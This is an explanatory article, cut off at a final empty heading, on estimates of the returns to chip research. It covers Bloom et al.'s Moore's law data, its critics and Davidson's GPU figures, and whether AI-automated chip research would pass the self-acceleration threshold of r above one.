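# Returns to research on AI chips: the published estimates and the threshold for self-acceleration

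## What the returns parameter measures and why the threshold is one

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run AI systems. Buyers judge them largely by price-performance, the amount of computation they get per dollar, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Price-performance has risen for decades, and so has the research effort behind it. Economists relate the two through a returns parameter, r, which is the number of times price-performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 3, doubling cumulative research on chips would double price-performance three times, an eightfold improvement.

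The number matters beyond economics because AI systems run on chips. If AI systems could also do the research that improves chips, better chips would run more of these AI researchers for the same money, and the larger research force would improve chips further. In the simplest model of this feedback loop, progress speeds up on its own when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. Most published estimates for chips lie between about 3 and 7. That looks like a wide margin, but it depends on a model with several strong assumptions.

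Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recounts a version of this loop that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling at regular intervals, and Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the labour that kept the trend going. Each doubling of chip speed would double the speed of the digital researchers and so halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Ord objects that sustaining the real trend has required more and more labour and capital. Later models use the returns parameter to account for these growing inputs.

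### What chip research covers

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish improving chip technology from writing better AI software and from building more chips. They use "chip technology" to mean the cognitive research and design work of semiconductor companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. NVIDIA designs processors, TSMC develops the manufacturing processes that turn silicon wafers into chips, and ASML builds the lithography machines that print the circuits. Gains at any of these firms count if they raise FLOP per dollar, whether by making chips cheaper to produce or by reducing the chips' electricity use.

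Building more factories of the existing kind is different from chip research, since it adds chips without improving them. Fully automating it would take robots as well as AI researchers.

A company can copy improved software onto every machine it owns, but an improved chip design contributes to the loop only as factories make new chips and buyers install them.

### Why feedback alone does not bring acceleration

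Engineers already use computers to design computers, so better chips power better chip design tools. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives this as an example of a feedback loop in an earlier technology, and names diminishing returns as something that slows such loops. In computer hardware, as in agriculture and drug development, maintaining a constant rate of progress has taken substantially more research labour as the easier discoveries ran out.

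Davidson and colleagues use a numerical example to show how a loop can feed back without accelerating. Suppose a system turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of the output. Two units go back in, so the inputs grow by 1%. Later the inputs reach 400, and the system is still reinvesting a tenth of its output. If output has doubled to 40, four units go back in and growth stays at 1%. If output has risen only to 30, three units go back in and growth falls to 0.75%. If it has risen to 50, five units go back in and growth rises to 1.25%. Output feeds input in all three cases, but growth accelerates only if output more than doubles when the inputs double.

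Their historical example of acceleration is human population. It took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, another 660 to reach 800 million, and then 140, 60 and 40 years for the next three doublings. More people grew more food, and they also found better ways of growing it.

The level of a technology reflects all the work that has gone into it, so the relevant input is cumulative research. A firm that doubles its research staff overnight does not immediately get chips that are twice as good. A team of 200 people supplies twice as much input in a year as a team of 100.

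### The law of motion

The standard equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Economists have since applied it to particular technologies, computer hardware among them. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data. In their notation it reads:

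(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left side is the proportional growth rate of A, the level of the technology, which for chips is price-performance. I is the research input at a given moment, measured in researchers or inflation-adjusted money. θ is a constant that sets the units and the general productivity of research. It affects how fast progress is, but not whether it speeds up or slows down.

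β measures how fast research gets harder as the technology improves. With β = 0.2, roughly the figure from the best-known study of Moore's law, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate that a fixed research force can deliver by about 13%. After five doublings, when chips are 32 times better, the same force delivers half the growth rate it once did.

λ measures what extra researchers add when they work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice the staff makes twice the progress. At λ = 0.5 twice the staff makes only about 1.4 times the progress, since people duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. Ord calls this the "stepping-on-toes" effect, and the one behind β "fishing-out". It is not obvious that human experience with λ carries over to AI researchers, who could number in the millions. On Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that the ability to divide, coordinate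 and recombine so much work may itself cap progress, and that models of intelligence explosions leave out the technology for doing this.

Suppose now that the technology improves at a constant percentage rate while research input also grows at a constant percentage rate. The left side of the equation does not change over time, so the right side cannot change either. The drag from A^(−β) must exactly offset the push from I^λ, which requires:

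λ × (growth rate of I) = β × (growth rate of A)

and therefore

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of I)

The returns parameter r is easy to compute from two growth rates. For the United States economy as a whole, Erdil and colleagues divide productivity growth of 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 by growth in research input of 5.15% a year and get about 0.27, which is far below the self-acceleration threshold of one.

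When input grows exponentially at a steady rate, its running total grows at the same percentage rate. The ratio of A's growth rate to input's growth rate therefore equals r, the number of times A doubles each time cumulative input doubles.

When λ is 1, this no longer depends on steady growth. Multiplying the law of motion through by A^β and adding up both sides over time gives:

A(now)^β − A(start)^β = β · θ · (research input accumulated since the start)

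Once A has risen far above its starting value, the second term on the left is negligible, and A grows as accumulated input raised to the power 1/β. With λ = 1, that power is r. With a lower λ, the right side adds up I^λ instead of I, so the result also depends on how the effort is spread over time. For example, with λ = 0.5, five researchers working for twenty years add about three times as much to A^β as fifty researchers working for two years, although both groups put in 100 researcher-years.

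If A and I have both grown exponentially, the data determine only the ratio between β and λ, not their separate values. In the US productivity data, the two series have a correlation of 0.974, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 annual observations then carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would. Studies commonly avoid this problem by setting λ = 1 and reporting β or its inverse.

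Some papers give the returns parameter as 1/β and others as λ/β. The two are equal when λ is 1, but a β estimated on the assumption that λ = 1 shouldn't be combined with a different λ. For example, a reader who finds β = 0.2 in such a study but thinks λ = 0.5 is more realistic might divide 0.5 by 0.2 and get r = 2.5. On a path of steady growth, the data behind that β imply r = 5 whatever λ is, because assuming a lower λ would have given a proportionally lower β.

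Ord uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β in the closed loop when it is written in terms of dA/dt. For λ = 1 and β = 0.2, Ord's r is 1.8, while λ/β is 5. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, so the difference is easy to miss, but their sizes are not comparable. The ratio λ/β, which counts doublings, is the "returns to research" in a Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), and in Erdil and colleagues' survey.

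### Deriving the threshold

To close the loop, suppose that AI systems do all the chip research, that a constant sum goes into chips for running them, and that each AI researcher needs a fixed amount of computation. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to price-performance. Chips that are twice as good run twice as many researchers for the same money. In symbols, I = c·A, with c a constant. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* makes the equivalent substitution for AI software, with A as the efficiency of the software and c as the stock of computing power. Putting I = c·A into the law of motion gives:

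growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as A rises. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises, and each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If λ and β are equal, A drops out of the right side of the equation and growth is exponential at a fixed rate. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. The threshold for r is one because r is λ/β, which exceeds one exactly when λ exceeds β.

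By the same expression, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), which equals 2^(λ(1−1/r)) because β = λ/r. The time each doubling takes is therefore the previous doubling time divided by this factor. The table applies the formula to a technology whose first doubling under full automation takes two years.

| λ | r | Each doubling time as a multiple of the last | Second, third and fourth doublings (years) |
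|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 4.0, 8.0, 16.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.63 | 1.3, 0.8, 0.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.57 | 1.1, 0.7, 0.4 |
| 0.14 | 5 | 0.93 | 1.9, 1.7, 1.6 |

At r = 3 and λ = 1, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings take about 5.4 years in total, so mathematically A goes to infinity at that point. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this to happen, and treats such a result as a sign that the model must stop fitting before then.

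The bottom two rows have the same r, but progress accelerates much more slowly with λ = 0.14 than with λ = 1. With λ = 0.14, each doubling is only about 7% quicker than the last, so the doubling time halves after roughly nine doublings, when chips are some 500 times better. With λ = 1, it halves after little more than one doubling. A higher r would make little difference when λ is 0.14. Even if research never got any harder, so that r was infinite, each doubling would be no more than about 9% shorter than the last. For λ = 1, the corresponding limit is Solomonoff's halving, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

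The value of r determines whether the loop accelerates, while λ mostly determines how sharply. If λ is 1, more than doubling r, from 3 to 7, only lowers the ratio between successive doubling times from 0.63 to 0.55. Uncertainty about λ affects the pace far more, and λ is the exponent that historical growth rates constrain least.

### What has to hold for the threshold to sit at one

One assumption behind the substitution I = c·A is full automation. Davidson and colleagues note that people still do almost all the cognitive labour of improving AI, so better chips add little research labour. When humans and AI share the work, doubling A doubles only the AI part, so total research input rises by less than a factor of two and the feedback is weaker than the formula implies.

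The substitution also holds spending constant, which makes the test hard to pass. Epoch AI makes the same point about software, where the parallel assumption is a fixed stock of computing power. If that stock grew, research effort could rise faster than efficiency. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for further research. In its model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. An appendix to *Estimating Idea Production* has a compact version, in which capital does the research and the economy reinvests part of its output in capital. The condition for runaway growth is then that r plus the exponent on capital in production exceeds 1. With an exponent of one third, an r above two thirds would be enough.

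In their review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek judge that machines that can build more machines would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, while automated research alone may not.

Other scarce inputs, by contrast, make a runaway less likely. The simple loop treats thinking as the only input to research. Epoch AI warns that its software version of the loop overstates the case for a runaway if progress also needs experiments whose computing requirements do not fall as the software improves. Chip research has the same problem because it needs physical equipment and test production, which extra AI researchers do not supply.

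r also has to stay constant. The law of motion has constant exponents, so in the model research gets harder at a steady rate forever and never reaches a limit, whereas real chips have physical limits. Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually in any technology that accelerates, so the acceleration would be one part of an S-shaped curve. An estimate of r from past decades describes the returns over those decades, but the loop would depend on the returns after automation. Davidson and colleagues also add the r values of separate loops together, so a contribution from AI software would lower the r that chips need on their own.

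Better designs increase research capacity only through new chips. If the owner of a research fleet spends the same amount every year and scraps each chip after four years, the average chip has about 54% of the newest chip's price-performance when price-performance doubles every two years, but 18% when it doubles every six months. Research input therefore falls further behind A as progress speeds up. This lag does not change the threshold, because at a constant growth rate the average chip's price-performance is a constant fraction of the newest chip's, so input remains proportional to A. But the lag makes the acceleration milder. When progress is so fast that recent purchases provide nearly all the fleet's capacity, capacity is proportional to A divided by A's growth rate, and the exponent λ − β in the closed loop becomes (λ − β)/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 and r = 3, each doubling then takes about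 0.79 times as long as the last, instead of 0.63.

Ord raises a more basic difficulty with timing. The equations above are continuous, which assumes that each tiny improvement takes effect immediately. Actual feedback happens in steps, and Ord calls the length of a step the generation time. It differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each step achieves. For example, a chip generation that takes two years and quadruples price-performance has a doubling time of one year. Ord proves that A can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. This seems out of reach for chips. Ord puts designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits, at the slow end of all AI feedback loops, on a scale of decades.

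Even if there is a minimum generation time, doubling times can keep shrinking as long as each generation brings a larger proportional gain than the one before. Ord finds it quite plausible that each generation would instead improve the technology by a fixed proportion. Progress would then speed up while automation shortened the generations. Once they reached their minimum length, the technology would improve exponentially at a faster but steady rate.

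## What the Moore's law study found

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that do its computing, doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compared this progress with the research behind it from 1971 to 2014. It found that keeping up the same pace took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. This is evidence that research runs into diminishing returns, and economists often cite it as such. But the same data imply an r of about 5, far above the self-acceleration threshold of one.

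At one doubling every two years, the transistor count doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years. An 18-fold increase in research is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of 5.1.

### How the study measured progress and research

Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the number of transistors on a computer's central processor, which is only a stand-in for price-performance. They assumed constant growth of 35% a year instead of estimating a rate for each year, because the count follows a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart. (The 35% is a continuously compounded rate, equivalent to doubling every two years or rising 41% from one year to the next.) They note that any recent slowdown in Moore's law would strengthen their finding that research has become less productive. A slowdown would also lower r, which would be 4.4 if growth had averaged 30% a year with the same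 research.

The study measured research effort by adding up the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment from around the world. The firms include Intel, Texas Instruments and Samsung, as well as once-prominent ones such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. The study then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result, called the effective number of researchers, is the number of skilled people the money could have hired.

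Dividing research spending by wages rather than consumer prices matters because wages rise as an economy becomes more productive. Suppose a laboratory employs the same 100 researchers for forty years while skilled pay doubles relative to prices. Its budget doubles after adjusting for inflation but stays the same when divided by wages. Bloom and colleagues needed a measure that stays flat when the number of researchers does, because they wanted to test the assumption, common in growth theory, that a constant number of researchers can produce constant exponential growth. Dividing by wages also gives less weight to less able researchers, if they earn less.

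R&D budgets also pay for equipment and materials, and the study converts this spending into researchers at the same graduate wage, so the effective number of researchers measures total research effort rather than headcount. If the study had adjusted spending for consumer prices instead of wages, measured research would have grown faster, by the amount that skilled wages outpaced prices. If wages outpaced prices by 1% a year, r would fall from 5.1 to 4.5. As more people go to university, the average graduate may become less able, and average graduate pay would then rise more slowly than the pay of a researcher of fixed ability. This would make the study overstate the growth of research and underestimate r. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of the graduate wage and got similar results.

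The 18-fold figure was 25-fold in an early draft, which the economist Brad DeLong quoted in January 2017. A 25-fold increase over the same 43 years would make r about 4.6. The working paper of September 2017 lowered the figure to 18, and Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) kept it in the version published in the *American Economic Review*. The growth rate of 35% also appears in the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020), a short summary of the published article.

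### Why productivity fell so fast in a field with high returns

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers. They treat growth in transistor counts as constant, so productivity in chip research falls by the same factor as the effective number of researchers rises. Although chips improved far faster than almost anything else, their research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. In the US economy as a whole, it fell more slowly, by 5.3% a year, and took 13 years to halve.

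The annual decline in research productivity depends on how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves and on how quickly the technology improves. The parameter β measures the first, and is calculated by dividing the decline in research productivity by the growth rate of the technology. For chips, this is roughly 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the whole economy, where productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year, β is 3.4.

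A β of 0.2 means that the industry needs about 15% more researchers to maintain its growth rate each time the transistor count doubles. With a β of 3.4, the economy needs more than ten times as many researchers each time its productivity doubles. The corresponding values of r are 5 and 0.3, and the second is close to the 0.27 that Erdil and colleagues calculated from other data.

The other cases in the study look much more like the economy than like chips. For research on corn yields, β is between 4.5 and 7.2, depending on which research is included, and for the sales, employment and market value of listed companies it is between 0.9 and 1.8. Bloom and colleagues describe the chip value as the lowest of all, but their table has one lower value, a β of −0.9 for a broad measure of cotton research. That research rose 1.7-fold between 1969 and 2009, but the growth rate of cotton yields rose by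 a larger factor, so research productivity increased.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip research expanded so much because computing is useful almost everywhere. Demand for better chips grew fast enough to make the extra research worth paying for, even as each researcher contributed less to the growth rate. A sharp fall in research productivity can therefore result from heavy investment in a field with good returns.

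All these figures assume that λ is 1. In an appendix, Bloom and colleagues use a λ of 0.75 instead, which reduces the annual decline in productivity from 6.8% to 5.1%. β also falls in the same proportion as λ, to about 0.15, so r is still 5.1.

### How the choice of firms changes r

A firm's R&D budget doesn't show how much of its research contributed to Moore's law. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were in semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. Bloom and colleagues therefore tried several measures. The narrow ones weight each firm's R&D by the share of its patents in semiconductors. The broad one counts all the R&D of specialised chip firms and applies the patent weighting only to conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. In some versions, they also halved the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that focus on memory chips or on chips for televisions and cars, since much of their research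 may have had little to do with processors.

The table gives their results with the implied β and r, taking growth in transistor counts as 35% a year throughout.

| Research counted | Increase, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| Narrow, conglomerates and newer firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 | 6.3 |
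| Broad, conglomerates and newer firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 |

The industry-wide measures give values of r between 4.6 and 7.3. Their estimates of how much research increased differ by more than a factor of three, but r varies much less because it depends on the logarithm of that increase. For r to be as low as 1, research would have had to increase as much as the transistor count did, by a factor of about three million.

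Intel's own R&D gives the lowest value, but a single firm is a poor measure of the research behind an industry's progress. In 1971 Intel was a young company, with only 0.4% of the industry R&D that Bloom and colleagues estimate for that year. On the narrow measure, its research then grew about 43 times as much as the industry's. Much of that growth reflects Intel's rising share of the work rather than the work becoming harder, but the calculation treats it as growth in the industry's total research. The calculation also credits Intel's budget with progress that depended on other firms' research, including research on the lithography machines that print its circuits.

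The blog Nintil used the study's data to show how much firms can differ. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel's R&D spending rose 6.7-fold before adjusting for inflation, while AMD's rose only 2.4-fold. But AMD stopped making its own chips and came to rely on TSMC, so its budget no longer covered manufacturing research. A firm can therefore appear to need less research because it buys the results from another company.

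Nintil counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, to get closer to the work of shrinking transistors. Their research spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or 8.1-fold after dividing by skilled wages. Nintil concludes that this matches the narrow estimate in the original study. However, the 8-fold increase took 43 years in that study and only 20 in Nintil's data. Moore's law implies ten doublings in 20 years, and research doubled three times, so r would be about 3.3. That is less than half the 7.3 that the narrow measure gives for the 43 years.

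Nintil also reports that adjusting for consumer prices makes almost no difference. Its calculation divides by 1.8, but the 55.5% inflation it cites implies dividing by 1.56. With that correction, the increase is nearly tenfold and r is about 3.1. Neither figure is a clean estimate for the industry, because TSMC was young and growing fast in 1995. Still, they suggest that r could be nearer 3 than 5 for recent manufacturing research.

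### Whether exponential growth is the right yardstick

Several critics object to measuring progress in percentages. DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, finds it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. By DeLong's count, chips had doubled in density 25 times since the early 1970s, making them some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would therefore add 32 million times as many transistors as the first did, and DeLong is not surprised that it would take 25 times as many researchers.

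Guzey, Rischel and colleagues quantify this objection in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021). Research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if an idea is defined as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. It rose about 64,000-fold if an idea is defined as something that adds a fixed number of transistors, because by 2014 the industry was adding over a million times as many transistors a year with only 18 times the research. Transistor-count data cannot show which definition is right.

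Bloom and colleagues concede that ideas have no natural unit. They write that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. In a reply printed with Guzey and colleagues' essay, Bloom and colleagues defend the percentage measure because rising living standards depend on exponential growth. They add that if some technologies have improved only linearly while research grew exponentially, exponential growth must be harder to achieve in those fields too.

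This disagreement is about what "harder" means, and it leaves r unchanged. With λ = 1, multiplying the law of motion by A gives the absolute rate of progress:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · I

Each researcher's contribution to the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), so it falls as chips improve if β is above zero. The number of transistors each researcher adds is proportional to A^(1−β), so it rises as chips improve if β is below one. Both happen at β = 0.2. The 18-fold fall and the 64,000-fold rise are two measures of the same returns. Guzey and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 4.8.

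DeLong's measure, absolute progress per researcher, is more relevant to self-acceleration. When λ is 1, this measure rises as the technology improves if and only if r is above one, which is the same as β being below one. Percentage growth per researcher can fall for decades even if r is well above one.

The value of r depends on the measure of output. If a chip's useful computing grew only as the square root of its transistor count, output would have doubled half as many times for the same research, and r would be about 2.5.

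Guzey and colleagues also criticise the study for changing its definition of an idea from case to case. The study measures medical progress in years of life saved and crop yields in percentages, although both life expectancy and yields have grown roughly linearly. This makes it risky to compare research productivity across fields. The problem matters less for chips, which they identify as the only case in the study with genuinely exponential growth.

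### What the research figures may leave out

Bloom and colleagues point out that their results would be misleading if they had missed a larger share of the industry's research in the early years than in the later ones. They tried to prevent this by including firms that have since disappeared or declined. If research in 1971 was nonetheless twice their estimate, it grew only ninefold by 2014, and r would rise to about 6.8. Correcting for research missed at the end of the period would lower r instead.

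Discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, can also improve chips without appearing in any chip firm's budget. Bloom and colleagues argue that such spillovers cannot explain their finding, because outside help would make chip researchers look more productive, and the data show a decline. The effect on r depends on whether this help has grown or shrunk. Suppose that discoveries elsewhere made each chip researcher 2% more productive every year. Without them, research productivity would have fallen by 8.8% a year instead of 6.8%, and r would be 4.0. This lower value would apply if AI sped up chip research but not the other sciences. If outside help has been shrinking, r is higher than 5. Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that it has, though they mention cuts in basic research as a possible reason for falling research productivity in general.

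They also suggest that established companies may do more "defensive" R&D, which protects their market position without advancing the technology. If chip firms do this, productive research grew more slowly than their R&D budgets, and the estimate of r is too low.

Guzey and colleagues combine several corrections to show how fragile the 18-fold figure might be. They begin with the narrow measure, which reduces the increase to 8-fold. Next they suppose that half of semiconductor research in 2014 served newer uses such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves a fourfold increase and an r of about 10.8. They then suppose that the most talented engineers moved to software and that the average chip researcher now produces a quarter as many ideas. This cancels the remaining increase, so there would be no diminishing returns to measure and no finite r. Finally, they suppose that ageing companies make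 research twice as difficult, which would mean that the underlying ideas had become easier to find.

Only the first of these steps is based on data about chip research. Guzey and colleagues present the other steps as a hypothetical exercise and say they find it implausible that the required number of researchers stayed constant. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that the effective number of researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005.

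The point about talent still partly holds, because the wage adjustment works only if pay reflects ability. Guzey and colleagues give the example of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, whom Hewlett-Packard paid about $25,000 in 1976, just 22% more than the average male graduate earned. If the industry hired less able people as it grew and paid them nearly as much, the study overstates the growth of research and understates r. A corrected value of r would suit an automated research force better, since identical copies of an AI system would not become less able as their number increased.

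Economists have more recently questioned whether research productivity has fallen in the economy as a whole. Among all US firms, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017, although they fell among publicly traded firms. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, this weakens the general claim that ideas are getting harder to find. But patents are an intermediate step between research and better chips. The estimate of r compares research budgets directly with growth in transistor counts, so it is still about 5 even if chip firms now obtain more patents per dollar.

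## Computing the parameter from growth rates

In 2023 Tom Davidson, who later wrote about the chip technology loop with Hadshar and MacAskill, estimated r from price-performance itself instead of transistor counts. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a series for output, such as FLOP per dollar.
2. Choose a series for research spending.
3. Convert the spending into constant units by dividing it by consumer prices or researchers' wages.
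4. Add up the spending over time, including research from before the series begins.
5. Divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of cumulative research.

Davidson did this for chips in general and for GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the computing for AI.

| Output | Period | Growth in FLOP per dollar | Growth in cumulative research | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
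| Chips in general | 1970–2018 | 53% a year | 7.9% a year | 6.7 |
| GPUs | 2006–2022 | 28% a year | 5.4% a year | 5.2 |

Between 1970 and 2018, price-performance doubled about 37 times and cumulative research about 5.5 times. Dividing the first number by the second gives the 6.7. Davidson adopted the GPU figure, 5.2, as a central estimate of current returns for a simulation. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation has separate production functions for hardware research, software research, and goods and services.

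The table uses continuous growth rates because they, unlike year-over-year percentages, are proportional to the number of doublings. Using year-over-year percentages inflates r. GPU price-performance rises 32.6% year over year and cumulative research rises 5.55%, and dividing these percentages gives an r of 5.9 instead of 5.2. For 1970–2018, the same mistake gives 8.5 instead of 6.7.

### Choosing the output

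The long-run figure uses price-performance values for only three dates, 1970, 2008 and 2018, which Davidson took from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI development. If the 1970 value were wrong by a factor of two, r would change by only about 0.2, because the error would be one doubling out of 37. The same error at one end of the shorter GPU period would change r by 0.8.

The GPU trend is based on much more data. Epoch AI combined two existing datasets into one of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, and found that speed per dollar of purchase price doubled every 2.46 years. Epoch left out older models because they predate general-purpose computing on GPUs and it could not check their specifications. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 2.24 to 2.72 years, which gives an r between 4.7 and 5.7 with research growth held at 5.4%.

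The choice of GPUs makes a bigger difference. The table divides Epoch AI's growth rates for different groups by the same 5.4%.

| GPUs included | Doubling time | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 models | 2.46 years | 28% | 5.2 |
| 26 models used in machine learning research | 2.07 years | 33% | 6.2 |
| Best value in each month | 2.95 years | 23% | 4.4 |
| 91 models with prices and 16-bit speeds | 2.30 years | 30% | 5.6 |

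Epoch AI suspects that the faster trend in machine learning GPUs partly reflects laboratories choosing better GPUs over time, which is not technical progress. The best-value trend may suit the feedback loop better, since a company buying chips for AI researchers would look for the most computation per dollar. The 16-bit row uses a less precise number format now common in AI, while the other rows use 32-bit arithmetic.

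Earlier estimates vary more widely. Epoch AI cites a 2019 estimate by Bergal in which 32-bit price-performance doubled only every 4.4 years, which would lower r to 2.9. Based on its larger dataset, Epoch AI considers doubling times above three years or below two implausible. Those limits correspond to an r between 4.3 and 6.4.

These prices also leave out electricity. Sun and colleagues (2019), cited by Epoch AI, found that computation per watt doubles only every three to four years. If electricity made up most of the cost of computing, r would be between 3.2 and 4.3. A chip's useful life matters too, because FLOP per dollar counts everything the chip computes before its owner scraps it. Cotra's figures assume a constant life of two years, which has no effect on growth rates. If owners have started keeping chips longer, computation per dollar has grown faster than speed per dollar, and r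 is higher.

### Choosing and deflating the input

To measure research, Davidson used the narrow, patent-weighted spending series from Bloom and colleagues, extended it beyond 2015 at its recent growth rate, and adjusted it for inflation.

Because r is a ratio of growth rates, an error in the size of the research budget cancels out if it is proportionally the same every year. Nobody knows the size well. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts global spending on chip research at about $100 billion a year and allows for a tenfold error in either direction. It starts from Intel's $17.5 billion in 2022 and assumes about 100 firms, with the second-largest spending half as much as Intel, the third-largest a third as much, and so on. A tenfold error would matter a great deal in a simulation that adds new research to the old total.

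The choice of which research to count does change r, as with Intel's budget in the Moore's law study. NVIDIA's R&D grew about 14% a year between 2005 and 2021, and dividing 28% by that gives an r of only 2. But NVIDIA's GPUs also depend on manufacturing research at TSMC, whose R&D grew only 4 to 5% a year. Davidson suggests that a narrow measure, limited to designing chips for AI, is more relevant in the short run, when designers can still adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI. A broad measure that includes electronics and materials science becomes more relevant once progress requires new kinds of computing.

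The estimate of r also depends on whether research spending is adjusted for prices or wages. Davidson assumes that skilled wages rise about 2% a year faster than prices. Dividing spending by wages would therefore lower the growth of cumulative research by roughly two percentage points, raising r from 5.2 to about 8.2 for GPUs and from 6.7 to about 9.0 for 1970–2018. There is a good case for using wages, since better chips add researchers to the loop rather than dollars. The case is weaker for equipment and materials, whose prices need not follow wages.

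Two estimates can be similar despite differences like these. The narrow measure in the Moore's law study gave an r of 7.3, from transistor growth of 35% and research growth of 4.8%. Davidson's estimate of 6.7 is close to this only because both of its growth rates are much higher, so the differences nearly cancel. Combining Davidson's output growth with the study's research growth would give 11, and combining the study's output growth with Davidson's research growth would give 4.4.

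### Annual and cumulative research

Davidson divides GPU progress by the growth of cumulative research, not of annual spending. The two grow at the same rate only if spending has grown at a steady rate for a long time, but Davidson's annual series for chip research grew by about 10% a year in its early decades and by only about 4% in 2000–2020. Dividing by 4% would give an r of 7, while dividing by the 5.4% growth in cumulative research gives 5.2.

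Growth in cumulative research lags behind growth in annual research. Suppose annual research has grown at 10% for so long that all past research adds up to ten times current annual spending. Growth in annual research then drops to 4% and stays there. At first, each year's research still adds about a tenth to the total, so the total keeps growing at nearly 10%. Its growth rate settles at 4% only as the total approaches 25 times annual spending, which takes decades. The last two columns assume that λ is 1 and the true r is 5.

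| Years since the slowdown | Growth in annual research | Growth in cumulative research | Growth in output | Output growth divided by annual research growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 12.5 |
| 10 | 4% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 8.4 |
| 20 | 4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 6.8 |
| 40 | 4% | 4.6% | 22.8% | 5.7 |

Dividing by annual growth ten years after the slowdown would give 8.4 instead of 5. If research had sped up, the estimate would be too low.

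The lag also affects forecasts made with r. Davidson guesses that chip research might grow by 17% a year once investors recognise the potential of AI. Multiplying by 5.2 gives price-performance growth of 88% a year, or a doubling about every nine months. But if annual research growth jumped from 5% to 17%, then after a decade cumulative research would be growing by only about 12% a year, and price-performance by about 61%. Davidson acknowledges this lag, and expects price-performance growth to take more than ten years to reach the full new rate.

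Adding up research also requires a guess about how much was done before the data begin. Suppose annual research spending grows by 6% a year and output by 36% a year for 48 years. If research had grown at the same 6% before the data began, the starting total would equal about 17 years of spending at the initial level, and r would be 6. Assuming a starting total of only five years' spending would make cumulative research grow by 8.4% a year on average, giving an r of 4.3. Assuming 40 years' spending would give an r of 8.3.

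The law of motion provides a check on this guess. With λ = 1, the growth rate of output equals r times the growth rate of total research. If output was growing at 50% a year when the data began, and r is 5, total research must have been growing at 10% a year, so the starting total was ten years' worth of research at the rate when the data began. A published r that relies on a starting total very different from the one calculated this way is inconsistent with the model used to estimate it.

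### When λ drops out of the ratio

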